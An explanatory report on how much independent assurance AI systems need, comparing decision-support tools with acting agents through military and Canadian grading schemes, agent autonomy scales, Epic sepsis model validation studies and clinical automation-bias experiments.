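# When AI Systems Need Assurance: From Decision-Support Tools to Agents That Act at Scale

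## What assurance is, and how an AI system can affect a decision

Assurance is evidence that a system and its controls work as claimed, judged by someone independent enough to object. According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the term comes from accountancy and was later adopted in cyber security and quality management. Organisations now want the same kind of evidence about AI systems, which have two broad roles. A decision-support tool produces information or a recommendation, and a person or another system takes the action. An agent chooses and carries out steps using tools that change something outside itself, such as by sending a payment, editing a file or closing an account. Agents are newer and can do a great deal before anyone checks their work, which raises the question of whether only agents need assurance or whether any AI system that influences a decision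 needs it too.

### Controls, and the evidence about them

A company might let its software pay supplier invoices of up to £5,000 without a manager's signature. The £5,000 limit is a control, meaning a measure that prevents, limits or reverses harm. The limit can still fail. Someone may have set it only in the test copy of the software, or a supplier may get round it by splitting an £8,000 bill in two. The company has assurance once someone outside the payments team has tested for such failures and written down the results, and has the authority to get the software changed if a payment gets past the limit.

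The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in its catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems. Controls are safeguards, and assurance is the "grounds for confidence" that they are effective. NIST counts a control as effective if it is implemented correctly, operates as intended, and produces the desired outcome. The payment limit could be coded correctly and apply to every payment, yet still fail to produce the desired outcome if suppliers can split a large bill into smaller ones that each fall under the limit.

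Engineers and accountants use the word "assurance" a little differently. NIST's glossary, following an international standard for systems and software, defines it as grounds for justified confidence that a claim "has been or will be achieved". ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, uses it for the confidence itself, which a reader can take from someone else's checking. Accountants also require the checker to be independent, which the engineering definition does not. The definition at the top of this section combines the engineers' requirement for evidence with the accountants' requirement for an independent judge.

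ICAEW uses the term "false assurance" for unjustified confidence that can mislead decision-makers. It can come from misunderstanding as easily as from fraud. Many readers suppose, for instance, that an audit of a company's financial statements covers the rest of its annual report to a similar level. Someone who took the invoice software's good score for reading invoices as proof that the payment limit works would be making the same kind of mistake.

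Even extensive testing would not give the company enough assurance on its own. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who work on safety-critical systems, explain why in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They start from the rule of thumb that a system that has run for n hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing, if nothing else is known about it. Showing by testing alone that an airliner's critical systems fail no more than once in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years. By the same reasoning, ten thousand correct payments in a row give roughly even odds that the next ten thousand will all be correct. Engineers can forecast further if they also have reasons beyond the test record to expect the system to work. If those reasons give them 95% confidence that the system has no faults,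 n hours without failure support a forecast of about 10n more.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want an assurance case, an organised argument that connects claims about a system to the evidence for them. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. They doubt that anyone can build an assurance case for the inside of a machine-learning model, because the model's behaviour comes from training and its workings are opaque. They propose trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler, well-understood parts that act as guards. The £5,000 limit is such a guard, provided the software cannot change it.

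### The main forms of assurance

Validation means testing whether a system performs as intended on the cases where people will use it. Validating the invoice software means testing it on the company's own invoices, including crumpled scans, rather than on a vendor's sample. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US banking agencies issued in April 2026 for statistical models at banks, divides validation into a critical review of the design, a comparison of the model's outputs with what later happened, and monitoring during use. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank needs to use a model sooner, the agencies suggest that it restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely until validation is complete.

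Independent challenge is critical review by experts who did not build the system and have the standing to get it changed. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge" and requires expertise, independence and organisational influence together. Review by an outside expert therefore falls short if the payments team is free to ignore it.

According to the Federal Reserve, internal auditors check whether the validation and the rest of the company's risk management are rigorous, and whether staff follow the policies. They generally do not repeat the validation itself. An external audit is done by someone outside the company. ICAEW describes a full assurance engagement as having five parts: separate parties who prepare the information, rely on it and judge it; a suitable subject; criteria to measure it against; evidence; and a written conclusion. If an outside firm runs an agreed list of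 checks and reports the findings without a conclusion, the work is useful, but accountants would not call it assurance.

Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or person meets a set standard. Accreditation is a check on the certifiers, carried out in Britain by a national body, UKAS. For AI, much of this structure is still missing. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the quality of the assurance services on sale as "currently unclear", and adds that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. The government chose not to certify assurance processes for now, partly because a certificate might imply agreement about good practice where none exists. These admissions are more credible because the government wants the industry to grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to more than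 £18.8 billion by 2035.

### Four ways to affect an outcome

Suppose a cleaning contractor reissues a £4,800 bill that the company has already paid, this time under a new invoice number. Suppose also that a fault in the company's invoice software makes it check for duplicates by invoice number alone. The company could have set up the software in any of four ways.

- It informs. The software shows a clerk the contractor's details and the line "no duplicate found". The clerk looks through the ledger, decides whether to pay, and makes the payment.
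- It recommends. The software marks the invoice "pay". The clerk can disagree, but now has to find a reason to.
- It acts after a person approves. The software prepares the payment and puts it in a queue with 200 others. A manager approves the queue, and the software sends the money.
- It acts alone within limits. The software pays any invoice under £5,000, up to a daily total, and nobody sees the contractor's bill until someone reconciles the accounts.

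The same software has the same fault in every case, but the cases differ in how many other things must go wrong before the company pays twice. If the tool only informs the clerk, the clerk must also overlook the earlier payment in a ledger that is open on the desk. An agent that acts alone makes the second payment without any further failure, because £4,800 is under the limit.

These descriptions cover how the systems are designed to be used, and actual use can drift from that. Human review, a person's check of a system's output before it takes effect, protects the company only if the person does the checking. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. If a clerk accepts every recommendation, the adviser in effect acts alone, and it may be worse than a system designed to do so. The company gave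 its agent a £5,000 limit because no person was watching, but it may have given the adviser no limit because the clerk was supposed to catch errors. In that case, a duplicate bill for £48,000 would go through as easily as one for £4,800.

### How much harm a fault does before someone corrects it

A simple multiplication puts advisers and agents on one scale:

harm before correction = actions per unit of time × time until detection × error rate × share of errors not caught by review × harm per error

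Without harm per error, the result is a count of wrong outcomes. The figures below are invented, and every column uses a 2% error rate. The adviser handles 40 cases a day, every day of the year, and a reviewer catches half of its errors. The agent takes 40 actions a minute with no review.

| | Adviser, fault found after 30 days | Agent, fault found after 6 hours | Adviser, fault found after 5 years |
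| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases or actions | 1,200 | 14,400 | 73,000 |
| Errors at 2% | 24 | 288 | 1,460 |
| Errors caught by review | 12 | 0 | 730 |
| Wrong outcomes | 12 | 288 | 730 |

The agent can do as much damage in fifteen minutes as the adviser does in a month. This speed is the main reason to worry about agents, and it matters even if the agent is just as accurate as the adviser. But the largest number in the table is for the adviser that nobody examined. At its steady pace, the agent would take about fifteen hours to do that much damage, and a company that reconciles its accounts every evening would probably stop it sooner.

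A company can also act on each factor. A cap on payments per hour lowers the first, monitoring shortens the time until detection, and validation should reduce the error rate. Harm per error depends on the size of each action and on how fully and easily someone can undo it. For instance, a company can recover a duplicate payment from an honest contractor with a phone call, but not from a fraudster. The company's figure for any of these factors is only a claim until somebody checks it. In the adviser example, if the reviewer catches a tenth of the errors instead of half, the number of wrong outcomes in a month rises from 12 to about 22.

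The formula gives only an average, and this weakness matters more for fast systems. If errors are independent, 14,400 payments at a 2% error rate will produce about 288 wrong ones, and very rarely fewer than 230 or more than 350. Now suppose that all the errors come from one shared fault, which makes every payment wrong under some condition, and that the condition holds for one six-hour stretch in fifty. Forty-nine stretches will have no errors, and the other will have 14,400. The average is still 288, but a company prepared for 288 bad payments would face fifty times that many in the bad stretch.

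A shared fault also affects the other factors. A reviewer who finds one of the errors plausible will probably find them all plausible, so a review expected to catch half the errors can catch none. But thousands of identical mistakes may be easier to notice than a few scattered ones, and may be detected sooner. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess their models together as well as individually, because common data, assumptions or methods can cause errors in several models at once.

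### Three answers

There is a decent argument for assuring only agents, which is the cheapest option, but it relies on human review to stop the errors of advisory systems. Human review is a control, and evidence that it works would itself be assurance of an advisory system. The argument is that an adviser's error has to get past a person who knows other things and is accountable for the result, while an agent's error can take effect without review and repeat thousands of times in an afternoon. Skilled assessors are also scarce (British assurance firms have told the government that they struggle to hire people with the full range of skills), so it makes sense to send them where no one else is checking. None of the sources cited so far argues for assuring only agents. EY's *Building trust through assurance in an AI-driven world* does contrast a language model, which might lead a person to a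 bad decision by giving them bad information, with an agent, which makes the decision with no person involved, but it concludes only that agents raise the stakes.

EY's position is closer to the broad answer, that any AI system that influences decisions needs assurance. It expects companies to want independent evaluation of the AI they build and buy, followed by continued monitoring. EY is one of the largest accounting firms and sells these services, so its forecast of demand should be treated with some caution. The Federal Reserve doesn't sell assurance, but its definition of model risk reflects the same reasoning. It defines model risk as potential financial harm from models, which may come from decisions that people make based on a model's output. Under that definition, it makes no difference whether a person or the system takes the final action. The adviser that ran for five years is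 a quantified example of this. However, a great many things influence decisions, some of them trivially. A company that had to review every one of them independently would soon be signing reviews that nobody had carried out, which would create false assurance on a large scale.

The graded answer makes the amount of assurance depend on how bad the consequences could be and how much authority the system has to act. Its appeal is that effort goes to systems for which the product of the two is large, whether the system is a fast agent or a slow adviser on grave matters. The UK government's 2024 introduction recommends a smaller range of techniques for low-risk uses and a more robust combination for high-risk ones. The Federal Reserve ties the rigour of oversight to materiality, meaning how much depends on a model's output, given the size of what it affects and the purpose it serves. *AI Assurance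 Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes that engineers identify the harms a system could do in its particular job and derive the required level of assurance from those. The British government, as noted, is promoting an industry, and Bloomfield and Rushby advocate their own method, Assurance 2.0, but the Federal Reserve supervises banks and has no assurance to sell.

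All of them grade systems by consequence, with much less attention to authority. Bloomfield and Rushby arrange systems along a line that ends with agents, but the line measures how much of the system is AI, not how much authority it has. A self-driving car sits near the low end because so much of it is conventional engineering, yet it steers and brakes without anyone's approval.

Grading is also difficult in practice because somebody has to assign the grade before the evidence is in. An adviser with 40 cases a day looks harmless, and would continue to for the whole five years. The Federal Reserve suggests that banks keep track of models they consider immaterial, monitor their performance, and watch for conditions that would make them material. That is sensible and takes little effort, but it is only monitoring. Unless someone outside the team checks the bank's judgement that the model is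 immaterial, the lowest grade comes with no assurance.

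## Safety standards that grade software by how much it controls

Well before companies began to use AI agents, military engineers were grading software by how bad an accident it could contribute to and how much control it had over equipment. Under the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard usually called MIL-STD-882E, they assess both for each software function, and the two together determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. The standard covers software that only informs people as well as software that acts.

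The 2012 edition is still in force, with one amendment, Change 1 of September 2023. The amendment added text about harm to civilians and made some minor edits, but did not change the software tables (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The Department of the Air Force (2026) cited the amended version in a safety instruction this May. A new edition may follow. By 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, according to a briefing published by NDIA, a US defence industry association.

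### Five degrees of control

For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. The Department of Defense does not rely on probability for software, because most software is written for one application and past failures can't supply a failure rate. Engineers use the software's degree of control instead, in five categories:

- Autonomous software controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else has a planned way to detect trouble and step in before the accident.
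- Semi-autonomous software also controls the equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. This category includes a display that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
- Redundant fault tolerant software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and several independent safeguards cover each known hazard. Software that supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions also belongs here, if it has the same safeguards.
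- Influential software supplies safety-related information that an operator uses to make decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident.
- Software with no safety impact neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies information that matters to safety.

Accidents fall into four classes of severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable someone, cause significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. A critical accident could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal accident could make someone miss a day's work or cost at least $100,000. Anything less severe is negligible.

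The standard combines the two scales in a matrix. Level 1 demands the most work and level 5 none.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, detailed design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Level 2 leaves out the analysis of the code, and level 3 also leaves out the analysis of the detailed design. Level 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Level 5 requires nothing further once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety.

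Severity counts for more than control in this matrix. Software that only informs someone gets level 3 if its error could contribute to a death, while software that acts alone but could lose at most $90,000 gets level 4. Level 3 requires more work than level 4, so a rule of assuring only agents would get both cases wrong.

A programme can skip the required work, but it can't then claim that the software is safe. If it leaves out any level 1 task, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk. The programme does the analysis itself, without an independent judge, but some independent review comes afterwards. A designated authority must accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it, and a representative of the users must formally agree if the risk is Serious or High.

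### A drug pump in three versions

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose a hospital can buy one whose software works in any of three ways, and that a wrong dose could kill the patient in each. (The standard is for defence systems, and civilian pumps have their own regulators, so this only illustrates the method.)

| What the software does | Control category | Level | Work required |
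| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displays a dose, which a nurse compares with the prescription before setting the pump | Influential | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| Recommends a dose, which a nurse must confirm | Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | The same, plus analysis of the design |
| Sets the dose alone | Autonomous | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code |

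The recommending version needs the same work as the autonomous one except the code analysis. Even the display needs two kinds of analysis and in-depth testing.

The nurse's confirmation may not be enough on its own to reduce the assurance work. Software counts as redundant fault tolerant only if several independent safeguards cover each hazard. For example, the pump might also have a separate circuit that refuses any dose above a fixed maximum, and a pharmacist might check the order. If the nurse's confirmation is the only safeguard, the recommending version looks more like semi-autonomous software. If an error could be fatal, that puts it at level 1, the same as the pump that sets the dose alone. The display could also move to a stricter category. If the nurse has no prescription to compare it with, the displayed dose is safety-critical information, and the influential category no longer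 fits.

Software that acts in bulk is harder to place than a pump that harms one patient at a time, because the matrix has no row or column for speed. The invoice software from the first section, for example, pays £4,800 bills on its own. One wrong payment is a negligible loss, which gives level 4. But a shared fault that misdirects 14,400 payments in six hours would lose about £69 million, which is catastrophic and gives level 1. Level 1 is the better classification because the Department tells engineers to consider the potential loss from a hazard, but the engineer has to think of the shared fault.

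A daily cap of £50,000 would bring the worst day's loss back down to negligible. Only the cap would then prevent the £69 million loss, so the code that enforces it should get the level 1 work. Controls matter more as software gains the power to act in bulk, partly because the harm a control prevents grows with the number of actions, even if each action stays small.

### Canada's grades for decisions about people

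Canada's federal government grades its systems mainly by their effect on people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to administrative decisions, which departments typically make when they deliver services. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope if it supports a decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision, so a program that scores applications for an officer to decide would be covered.

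The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that a department fills in before a system goes into production. The weighted questions cover the system's design, algorithm and data, the type of decision, and its impact. The score puts the project at one of four levels, from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). An archived version of the Government of Canada's *Guide on peer review* bases the levels on how long the effects are expected to last and how fully and cheaply someone can reverse them.

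Levels 2, 3 and 4 require peer review, according to the Government of Canada's current *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. At levels 3 and 4, the directive also requires a human to make the final decision. The department chooses its own reviewers, which is convenient but makes it easier for the department to avoid those most likely to object.

Canada and the US military use human involvement in opposite ways. In the military matrix, adding a person and other safeguards can lower the level and so reduce the amount of analysis. In Canada, a high level requires human involvement. According to the Government of Canada, carrying out the required measures doesn't lower the level, so a department can't reduce its review by having an official sign off. Only a new assessment with updated information can lower the level.

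The Canadian scheme is weaker than the military one when information is missing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so a department can get a lower level by not finding out. By contrast, a military programme that skips its level 1 analysis has to record a High risk.

### Scales for AI agents

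Newer scales deal specifically with AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent by the role that its user plays:

- An operator directs everything the agent does.
- A collaborator plans and carries out the work together with the agent.
- A consultant gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver gives permission, but only in specified risky situations.
- An observer watches, and can do little except shut the agent down in an emergency.

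"Approver" is the second most autonomous level, though the word may suggest close supervision. The agent decides everything outside the specified situations without asking. The nurse who must confirm every dose is closer to an operator. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, find the roles clear and widely applicable, but object that the scale offers no way to work out the consequences of choosing one level over another.

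The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives more weight to consequences. It scores a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, its authority to act, the reversibility of its actions, the sensitivity of its data and its "blast radius", meaning how many people a failure could affect. A system is high risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or if its user is only an observer. It is medium risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low risk if every score is 1. Requirements for low-risk systems include documentation and audit logs. Medium-risk systems also need controls such as a kill switch, a tested means of stopping a system's actions immediately. High-risk systems need stricter measures, including third-party validation.

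The average score can't separate medium risk from low under the rules Liu and colleagues set, although they say it helps to. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, and that score already makes the system medium or high risk. The highest single score nearly always sets the tier. This is cautious, but it loses distinctions that the military matrix keeps. For example, if the drug-pump software reads patient records, it probably scores 3 for regulated data, which makes all three versions high risk regardless of who sets the dose.

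ARC also includes decision-support systems among its seven types of agent, which is sensible for safety but stretches the meaning of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the term has no standard definition. OpenAI applies it to systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, and Anthropic to systems in which a language model directs its own work and use of tools. A pump that sets doses with conventional code might count under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's. If a rule required assurance only for agents, people could dispute whether it covered the most dangerous pump.

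Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil separate what an agent can do from what a company allows it to do. They give each agent a capability level from C1 to C5, which caps its allowed autonomy, from A1 to A5. The company then assesses whether the risk is acceptable and lowers the autonomy level if it isn't. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, where people call on the agent for one bounded task at a time, the company should redesign the application instead of deploying it. Software able to run a pump alone could therefore be kept at A2, where it only gives advice. They still see risk at A2, because bad advice can make human decisions worse.

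At A3, an agent may act if a person approves the action, someone can reverse it, or the company has another way to limit the harm. Changes that an agent commits to a code repository could qualify as reversible, but commands it sends to a chemical plant could not.

The separation is useful because otherwise an agent's authority tends to grow whenever its abilities do. But it leaves the key question, whether the risk is acceptable, to the company's existing risk questionnaires. The software also has to enforce the allowed level, because writing "A2" on a form won't stop a program from commanding the pump if its login still allows it. The relevant control is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

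There is still no evidence that systems with higher grades cause more harm. Liu and colleagues demonstrate ARC on an illustrative example, and Zheng and colleagues apply their framework to one deployed data-engineering agent. Such examples can show that a scale is usable, but not that it is accurate. To test accuracy, several people would have to grade a large number of systems independently, and their grades would have to be compared with later incidents. Until then, the tiers are organised expert judgement, which may well be better than no grading, but a low tier is not evidence that a system is safe.

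### When the human check exists only on paper

Many of these grades depend on a description of what people will do, and the description may be wrong. If the nurses confirm every dose without reading it, the pump in effect sets the dose alone.

The military matrix limits the damage from this mistake when an error could kill. The programme has done level 2 work on software that needed level 1, so it has missed only the code analysis. The gap is wider one severity class down, where the worst outcome is a permanent partial disability or a loss of a few million dollars. In that class, redundant fault tolerant software gets level 3 and influential software gets level 4. If people follow an influential tool's advice automatically and no other safeguard exists, the tool has had only some safety tests when it also needed all four kinds of analysis.

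The Department of Defense anticipates part of the problem. It ranks protective measures by effectiveness, placing removal of the hazard first and procedures and training near the bottom, and advises against relying on procedures and training alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. It also requires programmes to validate that every protective measure works, which would include the nurse's check. And it tells engineers to reconsider the control category when older software becomes part of a larger system. A display that was only influential could gain much more control if the hospital connected it to a program that sets the pump.

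The Department of the Air Force goes further in its rules for the Arnold test complex, limiting how much engineers can rely on a human check when they rate risk. It puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. If a main safeguard depends on a person, engineers there can't rate an accident as less likely than level C ("occasional" in the parent standard). An accident that could kill someone is still a High risk at that level, according to the parent standard's risk table.

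That range of error rates is wide. Suppose the pumps at each of two hospitals recommend 1,000 doses a day, one of which is dangerously wrong. If nurses at the first hospital miss one error in 1,000 and nurses at the second miss one in ten, a dangerous dose would get through about every three years at the first and every ten days at the second. Both hospitals could describe their system in the same words and get the same grade.

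The objection doesn't rule out grading, but a human check should lower a system's grade only after someone has measured how well the check works. A hospital could put known wrong doses into a simulation and count how many the nurses catch. It would have to repeat the test, because nurses' habits can change even when the software doesn't. Canada requires departments to update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. If officers stop reading the recommendations, the functions and scope stay the same, so departments would have to catch the problem in a scheduled review.

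## A hospital warning score that only advises

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages a patient's organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical records to hospitals, offers software called the Epic Sepsis Model that looks for early signs of sepsis. It calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold. The model can't order a test or give a drug, so a rule that required assurance only for agents wouldn't cover it.

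This system is real, unlike the drug pump in the previous section, and researchers have tested it at several hospitals. Other researchers have run experiments on whether clinicians notice when medical software gives them bad advice.

### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it adequately. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test that compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

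The team measured discrimination, meaning how well the score separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Epic model's AUROC was 0.63.

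At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis, and doctors had already spotted most of those cases. The model flagged only 183 stays in which a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find each such patient.

Epic objected that the Michigan team had set the threshold too low, which would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. But the model was already missing two thirds of sepsis cases, and a higher threshold can't reduce that number. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold at all. Epic also pointed to a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from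 sepsis. Deaths are the most important outcome, but an association alone can't separate the effect of the score from other changes in care.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. In Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A model can predict well which patients a hospital will later bill for sepsis and still be little help to a nurse at the bedside. Someone therefore has to check the definition of sepsis as well as the score.

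Michigan's result did not hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original model produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is good. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of several hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

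### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the model's threshold at each one so that it caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

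| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version had a higher AUROC than the original model in all four systems, where the original's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The warnings also came before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests, so they could in principle speed up treatment.

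The last row of the table makes the results less impressive. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is only about 42% of all cases. The thresholds also differ greatly. With Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, Michigan would have missed more of its sepsis cases, perhaps many more.

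An alert can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, without staff seeing the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

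The study was not designed to test whether the new version saves lives. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the new version and that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan team published its results.

### How advice harms patients

A wrong score can harm a patient only through what staff do or fail to do. If the model misses a case but a nurse notices the patient's condition anyway, the miss does no harm. The danger is that staff come to treat the lack of an alert as evidence that the patient is well. The model missed sepsis in 1,709 patients at Michigan, but doctors may have treated many of them in time, so that number is not a count of people harmed.

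False alarms do damage more slowly. Sepsis is rare enough that even an accurate model produces many of them. At MetroHealth, 1.8% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, and the new version correctly left 96% of the others unflagged. Out of 10,000 patients, the model would flag 108 of the 180 with sepsis and about 390 without it. A nurse who has answered nearly four false alarms for every real one has good reason to expect the next one to be false. This alert fatigue could make staff slower to respond to a correct alert than they would be if alerts were rare.

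Wong and colleagues found that suppressing repeat alerts for the same patient for eight hours after each alert greatly reduced the total, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate. They suggest having a nurse check the patient at the bedside to sort real cases from false ones, a step that would itself need testing.

Automation bias is the opposite problem, where staff trust the software too much. In guidance reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that clinicians may follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. The FDA expects both mistakes to be more common in an emergency, when clinicians have little time to consider anything else.

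### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how likely each of 50 mammograms was to show cancer, using the standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for every image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

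| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The adviser in this report's first section had a reviewer who caught half of its errors. The very experienced radiologists caught nearly half, and the inexperienced ones caught a fifth.

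These percentages probably don't carry over exactly to a real clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that readers in the experiment were responding to a simulated product. The product's error rate of 12 in 40 was also high. Readers might trust a real system more if it erred less often, and its few errors might then be harder to catch. Because every image came with a suggestion, the experiment doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have rated the 12 images without help.

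Other experiments compared readings made with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one in which the median reader's cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. Readers also spent less time looking at the cancers, which suggests that they were searching less thoroughly as well as deferring to the software.

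Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The groups were small, with 30 readings for each condition, but the result supports relying on expert users. A hospital would still have to arrange for experts to read the scans.

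Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explaining an AI model's predictions helps clinicians make diagnoses. They gave clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases, some with predictions from a standard AI model and some with predictions from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations of what the model had relied on. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with the standard model and explanations, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). It fell by 11.3 points with the biased model, and explanations did not offset the loss.

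*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the explanations highlighted the model's use of irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This gave the clinicians the information they needed to reject the model's advice, but it didn't help them.

In the same experiment, the standard model's advice made clinicians' diagnoses more accurate. If a real model behaved like the standard one in most cases and like the biased one in the rest, the figures above suggest that clinicians would diagnose more accurately with it than without it, as long as it behaved like the biased one in less than about 28% of cases. However, if the model went wrong mainly for patients over 80, it could improve a hospital's overall accuracy while making diagnosis worse for those patients.

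Advice also helped neurosurgeons in an experiment described by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the field. The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, and their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports better decisions, but all the advice in that study was correct. Such a study can show that clinicians accept good advice, but not whether they would reject bad advice.

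Language models may make automation bias worse, because they can sound confident when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

### Which software the FDA leaves alone

US law partly relies on clinicians to catch software's mistakes. Software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which brings it under FDA oversight. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some of it, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

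- It is not intended to analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
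- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

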